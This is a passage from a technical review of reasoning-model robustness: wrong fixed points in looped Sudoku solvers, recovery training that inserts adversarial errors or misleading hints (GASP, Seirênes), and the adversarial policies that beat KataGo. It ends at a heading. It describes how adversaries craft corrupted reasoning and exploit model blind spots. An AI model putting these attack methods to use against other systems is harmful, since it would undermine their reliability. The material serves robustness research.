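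To see how saddle points arise, the researchers trained a small looped transformer to solve eight equations in eight unknowns. Each unknown is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible answers. Early in training, the model had several stable fixed points, most of them wrong, and each run settled smoothly at a nearby fixed point. All the growth rates were negative, so by that measure the model was very stable.

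After about 150,000 training steps, the wrong fixed points lost stability and became saddle points. Accuracy and basin entropy rose abruptly. Growth rates were positive only for the unknowns that require several steps of elimination, not for those that simple substitution can find.

This model became sensitive to its starting state at the same time as it became able to leave a wrong answer. A test that scored only fast, smooth settling would have ranked the earlier, less accurate version higher. Lai and colleagues go further and call such slowdowns an inevitable consequence of hard problems. They found slowdowns in every model they tested, but this doesn't prove that every possible design would have them.

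### Finishing, stopping and being stable

A delay causes a wrong answer if the model reaches its step limit before it finds the solution. Krishna and colleagues ran two versions of TRM on 1,000 very hard Sudokus for 512 steps instead of the usual 16. One version uses attention to combine information from different cells, and the other uses a simpler network. The share of puzzles solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the attention version and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the simpler one. With the extra steps, each version solved more than two-thirds of the puzzles it had missed at step 16.

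The puzzles that the attention version never solved had slightly lower difficulty ratings than those it solved early. The ratings count how often a conventional solver has to backtrack, which may not be what makes a puzzle hard for TRM.

The study separates three properties. A model has finished when its decoded grid is first correct, it has stopped when its state barely changes between steps, and it is locally stable when small perturbations to its state shrink. The table gives the median factor by which one step of the attention version multiplies a tiny perturbation, first in the direction the state is already moving and then in the most sensitive direction.

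| Puzzles | Step | Growth along the model's own path | Growth in the most sensitive direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by step 16 | 16 | 0.83 | 26 |
| Solved later | 16 | 2.28 | 392 |
| Never solved | 16 | 3.44 | 529 |
| Solved by step 16 | 512 | 0.25 | 27 |
| Solved later | 512 | 0.31 | 27 |
| Never solved | 512 | 2.09 | 317 |

The model solves a puzzle before its hidden state settles. For 99.3% of the puzzles that the attention version solved late, the part of the state that holds the answer changed more at the solving step than at any earlier step. The state slowed down only after that step.

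A model can also stop without being stable in every direction. At every state the researchers tested, including those with a finished grid, pushes in at least one direction grew, but the answers still lasted. The attention version solved 875 puzzles. It never lost the solution to 859 of them, and it lost but then recovered the other 16.

The answers could last because a push that grows in one step need not keep growing in the next. In finished states of the attention version, a push in the most sensitive direction first grew about 28-fold but had shrunk to 0.11 of its original size after 16 steps. The next step apparently turned the push away from the direction that would have stretched it again. In the simpler version, the push was still 1.9 times its original size after 16 steps (confidence interval 0.9 to 2.7). *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* likewise finds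 that a bound on one-step growth can't distinguish chaotic from periodic behaviour.

Random noise can easily miss the most sensitive direction, because in a space of 99,328 dimensions a random perturbation typically has only about 1/315 of its length along any particular direction.

Growth along the model's own path is approximately the length of one step divided by the length of the step before, so a value below 1 mostly confirms that the model's steps are getting shorter.

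### A model that keeps the first answer it reaches

Some runs never reach the solution because they settle at a wrong answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examined the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), TRM's larger predecessor, mainly on Sudokus. Its error, averaged over many puzzles, fell smoothly as it took more steps. But on a single puzzle, the error usually stayed level for many steps and then dropped suddenly to zero, or never dropped.

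HRM's runs followed four patterns. It solved some puzzles almost immediately. On others, it stayed near a wrong grid before jumping to the solution. Some failed runs wandered or oscillated, while others settled at a fixed point with a wrong grid.

For one puzzle, Ren and Liu mapped a correct and a wrong fixed point. HRM reached the solution in one or two steps when it started nearer the correct point, but when it started nearer the wrong one, it stayed there for many steps or permanently. The grid at the wrong point broke fewer Sudoku rules than most grids close to it, so moving towards the solution at first slightly increased the number of violations. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM keeps the first fixed point it reaches, usually the one nearest its start, and that this resembles guessing more than reasoning.

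Ren and Liu describe the wrong states as attractors even when HRM eventually left them. This can't be strictly right, because HRM's updates contain no randomness, so a state in the basin of a stable fixed point can't leave it. The temporary traps must be saddle points, like those of Lai and colleagues, or regions where the state moves very slowly. Only the permanent traps can be stable wrong fixed points, which *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) calls spurious fixed points. *Resample the Answer* (2026) similarly reports that TRM does not escape "bad basins", which decode to wrong grids. Ren and Liu's evidence comes mainly from individual puzzles and doesn't show how common permanent traps are.

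HRM could also lose a correct answer. On very easy puzzles, with only a row or a single cell left blank, it kept a stable solution only about 75% of the time. In some cases, it never found the one missing digit. It had trained only on hard puzzles, and adding easier ones to the training data removed the problem.

The answer HRM settled on also depended on irrelevant details. Renaming the digits of a Sudoku, for example by swapping every 3 with every 7, doesn't change its logic. A majority vote over nine renamed versions of each puzzle nevertheless raised HRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 73.2%. The vote would have made no difference if HRM had given the same answer to every version, apart from the renaming.

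### Wrong answers that survive large noise

Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners*, provide the clearest evidence that a stable answer can be wrong. They studied 4,320 Sudokus that one trained copy of TRM still failed with a greatly extended budget, averaging 6,400 steps per puzzle. In 239 of these, the state had practically stopped at a wrong grid, changing by at most 2.5 millionths of its length per step.

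They added random noise to each of the 239 states, 16 times at each of seven strengths, and ran TRM for another 64 steps. The table shows four of the strengths.

| Size of noise relative to the state | Same wrong grid at the end | Valid solution at any step | State returned to its original neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 75.0% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 43.8% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 0% | 16.8% |
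| 1 | 100% | 0% | 6.8% |

No run at any perturbation strength found a solution, so these 239 decisions have perfect stability and zero robustness under this perturbation family. The last column shows that the hidden state was often at a different point after 64 steps but still decoded to the same wrong grid.

Correct answers behaved the same way. In a comparison group of solved Sudokus whose states had also stopped changing, every run kept the correct grid under noise as large as the state, but only 3.2% of runs returned to the original neighbourhood. For settled states like these, surviving random noise is therefore no evidence that an answer is right.

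The noise was strong but did not erase the original state. In a space with so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the state, so even at the highest strength the noisy state had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the original. Changing the state in a direction chosen using the correct solution recovered some of the failures that random noise had not.

The estimated spectral radius was below 1 in all 239 cases. The median was 0.92, at which a small error would halve about every 8 steps. However, the estimates passed a convergence check in only 128 cases, and none of them proves stability.

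Stable wrong fixed points were also a minority, at 5.5% of the 4,320 failures. In 4,073 of the failures, the state kept moving irregularly. Noise rarely helped these runs either, with only 0.13% ending in a valid solution at the highest noise strength, so an answer can stay wrong whether or not the state has stopped.

This may explain why Krishna and colleagues describe their unsolved runs as active. Their simpler version of TRM left 81 puzzles unsolved. If it had stopped at a wrong grid on 5.5% of these, that would be four or five puzzles, too few to affect a median.

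### New information and a fresh start

Shi and colleagues also tested whether new information could change a settled answer. They added one digit to the puzzle as a hint, treating it as a clue, then either continued from the settled state or restarted from the beginning. The table shows wrong grids where the hint gave the correct digit for a cell that TRM had got wrong, and correct grids where the hint was a wrong digit.

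| Settled grid | Hint | Correct after continuing | Correct after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct digit | 0% | 73.9% |
| Correct | Wrong digit | 100% | 15.1% |

Once TRM had settled on a grid, it kept it almost regardless of the hint, much like a language model that never changes its answer when challenged. A correct hint never moved it off a wrong grid, and a wrong hint never moved it off a correct one. In fresh runs, however, the same correct hint usually led to the solution, and a wrong hint usually prevented TRM from finding it.

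Failures also became harder to correct early in the run. Random noise added after two steps recovered far fewer of them than noise added at the start. This favours restarting a run that has gone wrong over adding noise to it.

The researchers used this idea in a search that tries tentative digits and equivalent versions of the puzzle, starting fresh each time. The search solved 99.7% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, compared with 98.3% for a method that adds random noise to the same trained models.

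Running TRM for longer (6,400 steps) and using its halting score to choose the final answer raised accuracy on Sudoku from 86.0% to 98.1%, but lowered accuracy on mazes from 91.6% to 85.1%.

### When wrong runs are more sensitive

Duraipandian, Boyane and colleagues (2026) report an apparently opposite result in *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems*. They studied versions of CODI and COCONUT based on GPT-2, which take six latent steps to solve GSM8K problems. They added random noise to the vectors representing the question and measured how far the latent vectors moved relative to their length. At noise levels of 0.01 and 0.1, the vectors moved further in runs with wrong answers than in runs with right ones.

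The most likely explanation is that many of these wrong runs had not settled. TRM shows the same pattern in unfinished runs. When Krishna and colleagues pushed the state at step 256, λ over the next 16 steps was −0.28 for solved puzzles, and the push shrank to about 1% of its size. For puzzles that the attention version never solved, λ was +0.53 and the push grew about 4,500-fold. Wrong runs can therefore be more sensitive on average even though some settled wrong answers are extremely stable. Shi and colleagues selected their 239 states because those states had stopped changing.

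The two studies also measured different things. Shi and colleagues recorded whether the answer changed, while Duraipandian and colleagues measured the distance between latent vectors. Measured by distance, many of the 239 wrong states would have looked sensitive to strong noise, even though none of their answers changed. Moreover, the latent vectors in CODI account for only part of the answer, as Chen and colleagues found by swapping them between runs.

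The type of noise may also matter, because the model can access noise in the question at every latent step, whereas Shi and colleagues disturbed the state only once. Difficult questions could also cause both more errors and more sensitivity. A better experiment would disturb the latent vectors directly, allow more steps, and compare how often the answer changes in correct and incorrect runs on equally difficult questions.

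Duraipandian and colleagues also report a "Lyapunov sensitivity", which compares the lengths of successive steps in a single run without perturbing the state. It shows whether the state is speeding up or slowing down, so a state that slows down near a saddle point would appear to be converging. They use this measure and two-dimensional plots to describe CODI as a stable attractor and COCONUT as an unstable, expanding system. Each run has six states and therefore only four such comparisons, which is weak evidence about long-term behaviour.

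### From puzzle networks to language models

None of the networks in these experiments has more than about 140 million parameters, and most of the detailed evidence comes from Sudoku. A Sudoku has one correct answer and a grid of fixed size, so a wrong fixed point is easy to recognise. This would probably be harder for open-ended questions, which may have many acceptable answers.

A model that writes out its reasoning can't have a fixed point in the strict sense because, as Farid notes, its text keeps growing, so it never returns to an earlier state. It can still get stuck in a looser sense. When the sampling temperature was too low in Farid's tests, a small reasoning model often rethought the same step until it reached its token limit.

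The remedy for TRM might not work here. When GPT-2 began to repeat itself, Farid tried raising the temperature and rolling the text back to the start of the loop. Both methods removed exact repetition, but neither produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. Farid attributes this to the context, which still contains the text that caused the loop. Discarding all the reasoning and starting again would be closer to what Shi and colleagues did with TRM.

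Local growth rates are also hard to apply to language models. Jaca and colleagues measured the parts of a language model separately and found that attention and feed-forward layers amplify small changes, while normalisation and residual connections counteract them. The effect on the answer depends on how these parts combine over thousands of tokens. Random sampling could also move a model out of a state that a deterministic network would stay in.

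Looped language models are the closest link to models that reason in text, because they repeat a computation on a hidden state before writing text. Lai and colleagues found fractal maps in Parcae, a looped language model, but only on one arithmetic task and after retraining it to take smaller steps than the original. They write about reasoning models in general, but their experiments did not include a model that reasons in text.

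A stable answer may be wrong regardless of these details, since language models also give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Researchers don't yet know how often a large model's hidden state settles at a wrong answer that new information can't change. Measuring this requires access to the hidden state at every step, which outsiders don't have for closed models. If OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, as The Information's labels suggest, only OpenAI could run these tests on it.

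## Training models to recover from errors

Appending "Wait" or restarting a run can correct a single answer, but changing how the model behaves next time requires different training. Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes its correct attempts more likely and its wrong ones less likely.

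Rewarding correct answers on clean problems gives a model little direct practice in recovering from errors. If a model makes a serious error in 10% of attempts and recovers in half of those, only 5% of attempts contain a successful recovery, and these earn the same reward as attempts with no serious error. The training also includes no faulty passages from tools or other models. But the model gets some practice from its own mistakes, and Li and Goyal found that ordinary reinforcement learning improved recovery considerably in two small models.

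### How GASP works

Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, provide this practice by inserting errors deliberately. Their method, GASP, trains one model in two roles. The polluter damages a chain of reasoning, and the agent tries to reach the right answer anyway. Training proceeds as follows:

1. The model attempts a mathematics problem four times. GASP uses the problem only if all four answers are correct, so that later failures mostly reflect the inserted error.
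2. The model writes a new correct chain. GASP cuts it at the start or after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length, and takes roughly the next 10% as a window to corrupt.
3. The polluter edits the window so that it still reads naturally but contains at least one false mathematical statement.
4. The agent receives the question, the chain up to the cut and the corrupted window, and continues to an answer. Its instructions don't mention errors.
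5. The agent earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The polluter earns the opposite.

In the notebook problem, if the polluter changes 12 to 15, the agent earns its reward for answering 14, and the polluter earns its reward if the agent answers 17. The polluter edits only the reasoning, so it can't earn its reward by changing the correct answer. Training alternates between five updates to the agent and five to the polluter, so the errors should become harder to handle as the agent improves.

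### Learning when almost every attempt fails

GASP uses a common form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares attempts within a group. Each attempt gets an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

GASP samples 64 continuations of each corrupted chain. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about 7.9 and that of each failure is −0.13. If all 64 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If each continuation recovers with probability p, at least one of the 64 succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴, which is 47% for p = 1% but only 6% for p = 0.1%.

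GASP therefore also trains the model to imitate its own repairs. The model receives the original and corrupted windows together and writes a short repair, such as "Wait, 3 × 4 is 12, so the notebooks cost $12." Training then makes the model more likely to write this repair when it is given only the corrupted window. This imitation has a small weight, which falls to zero by the end of training.

A stronger model could write better repairs, but the trained model would be less likely to produce them. Li and colleagues derive that the immediate benefit of imitating a repair is roughly proportional to the probability the model already assigns to it. The derivation assumes that several other terms are negligible, so the experiments are better evidence. Across models, recovery on GSM8K was 34% to 44% without imitation, 53% to 67% after training to imitate GPT-5's repairs, and 96% to 99% after training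 to imitate the model's own repairs.

Successes may not have been as rare as the explanation requires. Before training, the models recovered in 12% to 15% of test cases. If every problem had a 12% chance of recovery, almost every group of 64 would contain a success. Successes would be rare only if they were concentrated on a few problems, or if the training errors were much harder to recover from than the test errors.

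### What GASP improved

The table gives results before and after training. The two middle columns cover problems that the model always solved without interference.

| Model | Clean GSM8K problems | GSM8K with a corrupted window | First error found and explained | Own wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 58.7% → 70.3% | 12.4% → 95.6% | 12.1% → 87.4% | 0.2% → 6.1% |
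| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 67.9% → 72.4% | 14.3% → 98.6% | 13.8% → 90.2% | 0.2% → 8.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% → 82.9% | 13.8% → 98.2% | 15.4% → 92.8% | 2.3% → 9.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.9% → 93.7% | 14.7% → 98.7% | 18.2% → 95.1% | 4.2% → 10.7% |

GPT-5 wrote the corrupted windows for the test, but the errors were the same general kind as in training. The last two columns report different tests. In one, the model reviews another solution and explains its first error. Performance also rose when the solutions were computer programs, from 13.5% to 91.6% for Qwen3-8B. On the full set of mathematical solutions, including those to problems the model couldn't reliably solve, it improved from 16.2% to 72.7%.

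In the other test, the model is given its own wrong answer and has to correct it. The trained models succeeded in only 6% to 11% of cases. GASP inserts errors into problems the model can already solve, but the model's own wrong answers often come from problems it can't solve. The training therefore seems better at teaching a model to return to a solution it can already produce than to find a new one.

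On the full GSM8K benchmark, recovery was 46 to 57 points lower when the polluter did not learn during training. But it was only 3 to 5 points lower when the polluter was GPT-5, which did not learn either. For training, it may matter more that the errors are convincing than that they adapt.

The size of GASP's gains is uncertain because some of the scores before training are surprisingly low. Von Recum and colleagues found that R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B still answered correctly 82% of the time after an early wrong step, compared with 12.4% in the GASP paper. Qwen3-4B scored 19.8% on altered versions of five-option common-sense questions whose originals it always answered correctly, which is about the same as guessing. DeepScaleR scored 25.6% on altered versions of the GSM8K problems it always solved in their original form, but 39.2% on altered versions of the full set, which includes harder problems.

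Unfinished or badly formatted answers could explain such scores. GASP limited answers to 1,024 tokens during training. If the tests used the same limit, a model that had learned to finish sooner would also appear more robust. Reasoning lengths would help settle this, but Li and colleagues don't report them.

### Training against misleading hints

*Seirênes* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adds a misleading hint to the question rather than altering the reasoning. One model again both writes the hints and solves the problems. For each problem, it makes eight ordinary attempts, writes two hints, and makes eight more attempts with each hint. A hint's reward is the success rate without it minus the success rate with it. If the model solves the problem in seven of eight ordinary attempts and two of eight hinted ones, the reward is 0.625. If only one ordinary attempt succeeded, the reward could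 be at most 0.125. The reward therefore favours hints that make the model fail problems it can otherwise solve.

The reward alone can't show whether a hint is misleading or adds a condition that changes the correct answer. In the notebook problem, for example, "Remember the $1 discount" might be a distraction or new information. The hints therefore need the same checks as edited questions in a stability test.

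The model also trains on its ordinary attempts, which helps preserve its performance on clean problems. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks without hints. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, used only ordinary attempts and the same computing budget.

| Model | Before training | DAPO | Seirênes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.8% | 17.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.8% | 52.1% | 58.0% |
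| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 56.7% | 60.1% | 63.9% |

Hints that evolved with the model worked better than hints written in advance, even those written by Gemini 3 Flash. This supports the idea that fixed distractions become less useful once the model can resist them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B on families of distractions that it had not trained on. The loss of accuracy fell from 9.4 before training to 4.9 after on altered MMLU questions, and from 19.0 to 16.2 on altered OpenBookQA science questions. It barely changed on arithmetic problems with irrelevant text, going from 3.0 to 3.1. Resistance to misleading hints therefore carried over to some families but not all. They did not include the DAPO model in this comparison, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for part of the improvement.

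### How a teacher's weakness passes to a student

Many small reasoning models learn by imitating solutions from a larger teacher model. Li and Goyal tested how the choice of teacher affects a student's recovery from reasoning about an unrelated problem. They trained models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on correct solutions from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups reached similar benchmark scores, but the students of AM-Thinking-32B, the teacher that recovered worst, recovered significantly less often than the others.

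This can happen because imitation trains the student to maximise the probability of each token the teacher wrote, given the text before it. In a correct solution, that text is mostly free of errors, so the student learns little about what to write after one. Its behaviour after an error depends on how it generalises from the teacher's style.

Suppose one teacher writes "3 × 4 = 15. Wait, that should be 12. 12 + 2 = 14", and another writes "3 × 4 = 12. 12 + 2 = 14". A filter for correct answers accepts both solutions, but only the first shows recovery from an error. A student of the second teacher could learn to solve the problem equally well without learning to check a faulty step. Li and Goyal attribute the inherited weakness to reasoning style, but their experiment doesn't identify which feature of the style causes it.

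Reinforcement learning largely removed this weakness. Li and Goyal continued training the two students of AM-Thinking-32B with ordinary GRPO, without inserting errors. Recovery improved by 15.3% to 28.9% (apparently percentage points), while benchmark scores rose by 5.4% to 7.6%. This closed the gap with the students of the other two teachers. Li and Goyal suggest that it helped to train the students on their own failed attempts and reward them for recovering.

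GASP without imitation gained a similar amount, 22 to 30 points, on its own recovery test. The tests and models differ, but the similarity makes it unclear how much of that gain came from the inserted errors. Finding out would require training the same models with GRPO on clean problems for the same amount of computation, and Li and colleagues don't report that comparison.

Data selection had a less consistent effect. Li and Goyal compared sets of 600 and 800 carefully chosen examples with sets of about 8,000. Models trained on the small sets did not always recover worse, but their recovery varied widely between checkpoints (versions saved during training) that had similar benchmark scores. A developer who chooses a checkpoint by its benchmark score could therefore, by chance, get one that recovers poorly.

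### Making correct solutions attract nearby states

Recurrent models face a similar mismatch between training and use. *Flow Reasoning Models* (2026) studies networks that receive a noisy version of a puzzle's solution, predict the clean solution, and feed that prediction back in to predict again. In conventional training, the prediction fed back comes from a single pass, but in use the model feeds back its predictions many times and encounters errors that were absent from training. It can then treat its own confident mistake as reliable evidence and settle on it.

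The remedy, called Fixed-Point Forcing, resembles GASP without the polluter. The model first runs for several steps on its own predictions. It is then given the resulting prediction, including any mistakes, and trained to make its next prediction closer to the correct solution, so that it learns to correct errors it makes itself.

On Sudoku-Extreme, Fixed-Point Forcing raised the share of puzzles solved from 32.6% to 99.2%, averaged over three training runs. With conventional training, successive predictions became more alike even as they moved further from the correct solution, and the size of the change between predictions did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. After Fixed-Point Forcing, it distinguished them almost perfectly, because the model settled mainly on correct solutions. The experiments did not disturb the settled states, so they don't show how large a disturbance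 a correct solution could withstand.

### Why stability needs a correct target

Another approach rewards stability directly. Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, add terms to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a state h and an update F, simplified versions of two of these terms are

equilibrium loss = [h − F(h)]²

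stability loss = [max(0, average of ∂Fᵢ/∂hᵢ − 1)]²

The first term is zero at a fixed point. The second penalises the model if the derivative of each component's new value with respect to its old value exceeds 1 on average. Keeping this average at or below 1 is necessary for stability in Es'kin and Smorkalov's continuous version of the model but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if a model has two components and each step multiplies an error in one by 1.5 and erases an error in the other, the average is 0.75. There is no penalty, yet the first error keeps growing. Es'kin and Smorkalov use the average because checking every condition for stability would take too much computation.

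Neither loss term includes the correct answer. Suppose only the positive fixed point is correct in the earlier example, F(h) = tanh(2h). Both losses are zero at both stable fixed points, so they do not favor the correct one. Changing the update to tanh(3h) makes each step shrink a small deviation from either stable fixed point to about 3% of its size, compared with 17% before. Training for stability alone can therefore make a wrong answer harder to correct.

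A separate loss has to compare the model's answer with the correct one, as in Es'kin and Smorkalov's model. The equilibrium and stability terms had little effect on that model's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme. Adding equilibrium terms raised it from 80.3% to 80.5% in one configuration and from 84.1% to 84.9% in another, while adding stability terms lowered it from 78.3% to 77.9%. The best version reached 93.7%, but it also included other changes, such as random noise during training. These results are for undisturbed puzzles, so they don't show whether the terms made answers more robust.

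Even if a model's stability is tied to correct answers on its training puzzles, it may still fail on new ones. Glass and colleagues trained a spherical fixed-point reasoner, a model designed to settle at a stable state, on 1,000 Sudokus to compare it with their own model. The reasoner learned to solve every training puzzle, but its accuracy on new puzzles peaked at 73.6% and ended at 14.7%. Its developers had reported 96.6% after training it on five times as many puzzles. The result shows that recovery needs to be measured on puzzles outside the training set, though it doesn't show whether the failed runs settled on wrong grids.

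### Testing the trained model

A fair test of recovery training holds out whole families of perturbations as well as individual problems. If a model trains on wrong arithmetic, success on new examples of wrong arithmetic shows only that it has learned to handle that kind of error. The test should include other families, such as paraphrases, switched units and passages about another problem. The last would be especially informative for GASP, because QwQ-32B recovered much better from wrong steps than from a change of subject. Researchers can also hold out a different family in each training run.

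The next step is to run a new adaptive attack on the trained model. GASP's polluter shares its weights with the agent, so the two may have the same blind spots, and the polluter's instructions restrict it to certain edits. Researchers could freeze the trained agent and train a separate polluter with more freedom and a larger budget. They should also run the same attack on the original model. If the attack fails against both models, it is probably too weak to show that training helped.

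The test should also measure reasoning length and accuracy on clean problems, since a model might recover more often simply by rechecking every line. Testing at several token limits would show whether an improvement comes from better recovery or from a change in length.

Researchers also need to test whether the model accepts valid corrections. In GASP's training, the inserted window is always wrong, so a model could do well by rejecting any text in that position. The error-finding score doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't measure how often the model reports errors in correct solutions. A paired test would insert a wrong step after correct reasoning in some cases and a valid correction after faulty reasoning in others.

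Suppose training raises recovery from misleading passages from 60% to 95% but lowers acceptance of valid corrections from 80% to 40%. If a quarter of the passages are misleading and the rest are valid corrections, the share of right answers falls from 75% to about 54%, a drop that a test using only misleading passages would miss.

Training can improve a model's recovery from distractions without making it worse at using correct partial reasoning from a stronger model. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved both abilities in Li and Goyal's models, and their scores for using partial reasoning rose by 8.3% to 8.7%.

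## Judging what a passed stability test shows

Suppose testers paraphrase a large set of school arithmetic problems, and a model gets at most 1% of them wrong. Calling the model "robust" usually implies that it will also cope with other problems, other kinds of disturbance, larger or repeated disturbances, longer tasks, and people trying to make it fail. A model can pass the original test and fail after any one of these changes, so each needs its own evidence.

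### Where the inference can fail

The 1% is an average over the problems in the test, and it applies to new problems only if they are similar to those. Testers often keep problems that the model solves reliably, and these probably have wide margins. Subject matter can also make a large difference. When Nikeghbal and colleagues presented arguments for wrong answers, models gave way about four times as often on moral disputes as on elementary mathematics.

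A disturbance only slightly larger than those tested can cause a sudden jump in failures, because an answer can't change until the disturbance exceeds that answer's margin. A test that records only answers can't show how close the model came to failing.

Disturbances can also add up. Two edits that each narrow a 2-point gap by 1.2 points leave the answer unchanged separately but flip it together. A test that applies one edit at a time could find no failures in a model that fails under every pair of edits. Repeated wrong steps harmed weak models much more than strong ones in von Recum and colleagues' tests.

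Longer tasks give a model more chances to fail. If a task requires 100 decisions, each fails independently 1% of the time, and any failure spoils the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) similarly argues that when software agents must satisfy many conditions at once, the chance of handling all of them correctly falls geometrically with the number of conditions. To keep the task's failure rate at 1%, each decision can fail only about 0.01% of the time, and showing this would take about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. This calculation overstates the risk if the model repairs its errors or if failures cluster in a few tasks, but a test of single decisions can't establish either.

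### How much an untested family can matter

Let u be the share of disturbances in use that come from untested families, and q the highest plausible failure rate for the tested ones. The untested disturbances could all cause failures, so

total failure rate ≤ (1 − u) × q + u

If 95% of disturbances come from a tested family with a failure rate of at most 1%, and the other 5% are untested, the overall failure rate is at most 0.95 × 1% + 5% = 5.95%. This limit assumes that every untested disturbance causes a failure. If only 10% of them did, the overall rate would be at most 1.45%.

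The untested share accounts for most of the overall limit. Reducing the failure limit for the tested family from 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall limit only to about 5.1%. Testing enough new families to leave only 1% of disturbances untested would lower it to about 2%, if the failure limit for the tested ones stayed at 1%. For this model, adding families is far more useful than running more paraphrases.

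The 95% figure also needs evidence, which might come from a sample of real requests sorted by hand. The figure could become outdated when the model gets new users or starts reading web pages.

The calculation is useless against an adversary who can always choose an untested disturbance, because u is then 100% and the limit rises to 100%, which is true of any system. Limiting the adversary to the tested family doesn't help much either, because the 1% is an average. It could mean that one in every hundred paraphrases of each question causes a failure, and an adversary who can find that paraphrase would always succeed.

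### Stable under paraphrase, unstable under templates

Rhodes's experiments show how different two harmless-looking families can be. Four language models classified individual conditions from laws and company rules as "decidable" or needing "judgment". A condition is decidable if a fixed procedure can check it (for example, whether a firm keeps its logs for 24 months) and needs judgment if someone has to interpret it (for example, whether a disclosure is adequate).

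Rhodes then reworded the conditions in two ways and counted how often each model contradicted its own label. The first used paraphrases that a language model wrote and checked. The second placed the condition in neutral templates, without using a language model. Conditions are called borderline if the four models had originally disagreed on them and clear if they had agreed.

| Model | Paraphrase, borderline | Paraphrase, clear | Template, borderline | Template, clear |
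|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 8% | 44% | 7% |
| Claude Opus | 28% | 6% | 33% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet | 25% | 8% | 13% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 16% | 10% | 20% | 27% |

On borderline conditions, GPT-4o was the most stable model under paraphrase (15% instability) and the least stable under templates (44%). Its 15% under paraphrase was not significantly higher than its 8% on clear conditions. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the 44%, since GPT-4o reproduced 97.2% of its labels when Rhodes repeated the original classification months later. Claude Sonnet showed the opposite pattern, so templates are not simply a stronger version of paraphrasing.

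Rhodes attributes GPT-4o's apparent stability to its answering "judgment" almost regardless of the condition. A model that always gave that answer would never flip, even if it ignored the question. The paper's counts for conditions taken from regulations support this explanation. GPT-4o called 41 of the 231 conditions decidable, and all four models agreed on 33 of those. The other 8 were among the roughly 141 contested conditions, so GPT-4o answered "judgment" on about 94% of the contested conditions.

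A model that answered at random with that bias would label two versions of a condition differently only about 11% of the time (2 × 0.94 × 0.06), so a low flip rate is weak evidence that GPT-4o recognised the same condition in different words. The templates apparently disrupted the habit, but this is an inference, because Rhodes did not test the habit separately and the two families used different numbers of borderline conditions (134 and 172).

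Testers can check whether a model seems stable because it favors one answer by comparing its answers across unrelated questions. If its answers to two versions of the same question match hardly more often than its answers to versions of two different questions, its stability comes mostly from that preference. Including edits that should change the answer also helps.

GPT-4o had been the model most reluctant to call conditions decidable, but that reluctance did not carry over to new problems either. On 73 rules for a working credit agent, it called 62 conditions decidable, more than any other model did. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 are also old models, so these flip rates don't describe current ones.

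### KataGo and opponents that play badly

The Go program KataGo is the best-documented case of a system that seemed reliable until someone searched for its weaknesses. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move. An opponent's move usually changes the best reply, so it isn't a perturbation as defined earlier, but here too, good results against ordinary opponents may not extend to hostile ones.

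There were good reasons to expect the Go program KataGo to hold up against an adversary. It was far stronger than any human, and it had learned by playing against itself, which should expose weaknesses that an opponent could exploit. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this by training a second program solely to beat KataGo. This adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies.

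The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, and several simple hand-written attacks also did badly against it.

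The old adversary lost all 1,000 games, which gives a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on its win rate by the usual formula for zero observed failures, but that limit applied only to that adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the defended program. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, a setting at which they estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo without the passing rule lost 72% of 50 games.

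The new adversary led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary otherwise played poorly and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot.

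### Defences that stopped only the known attack

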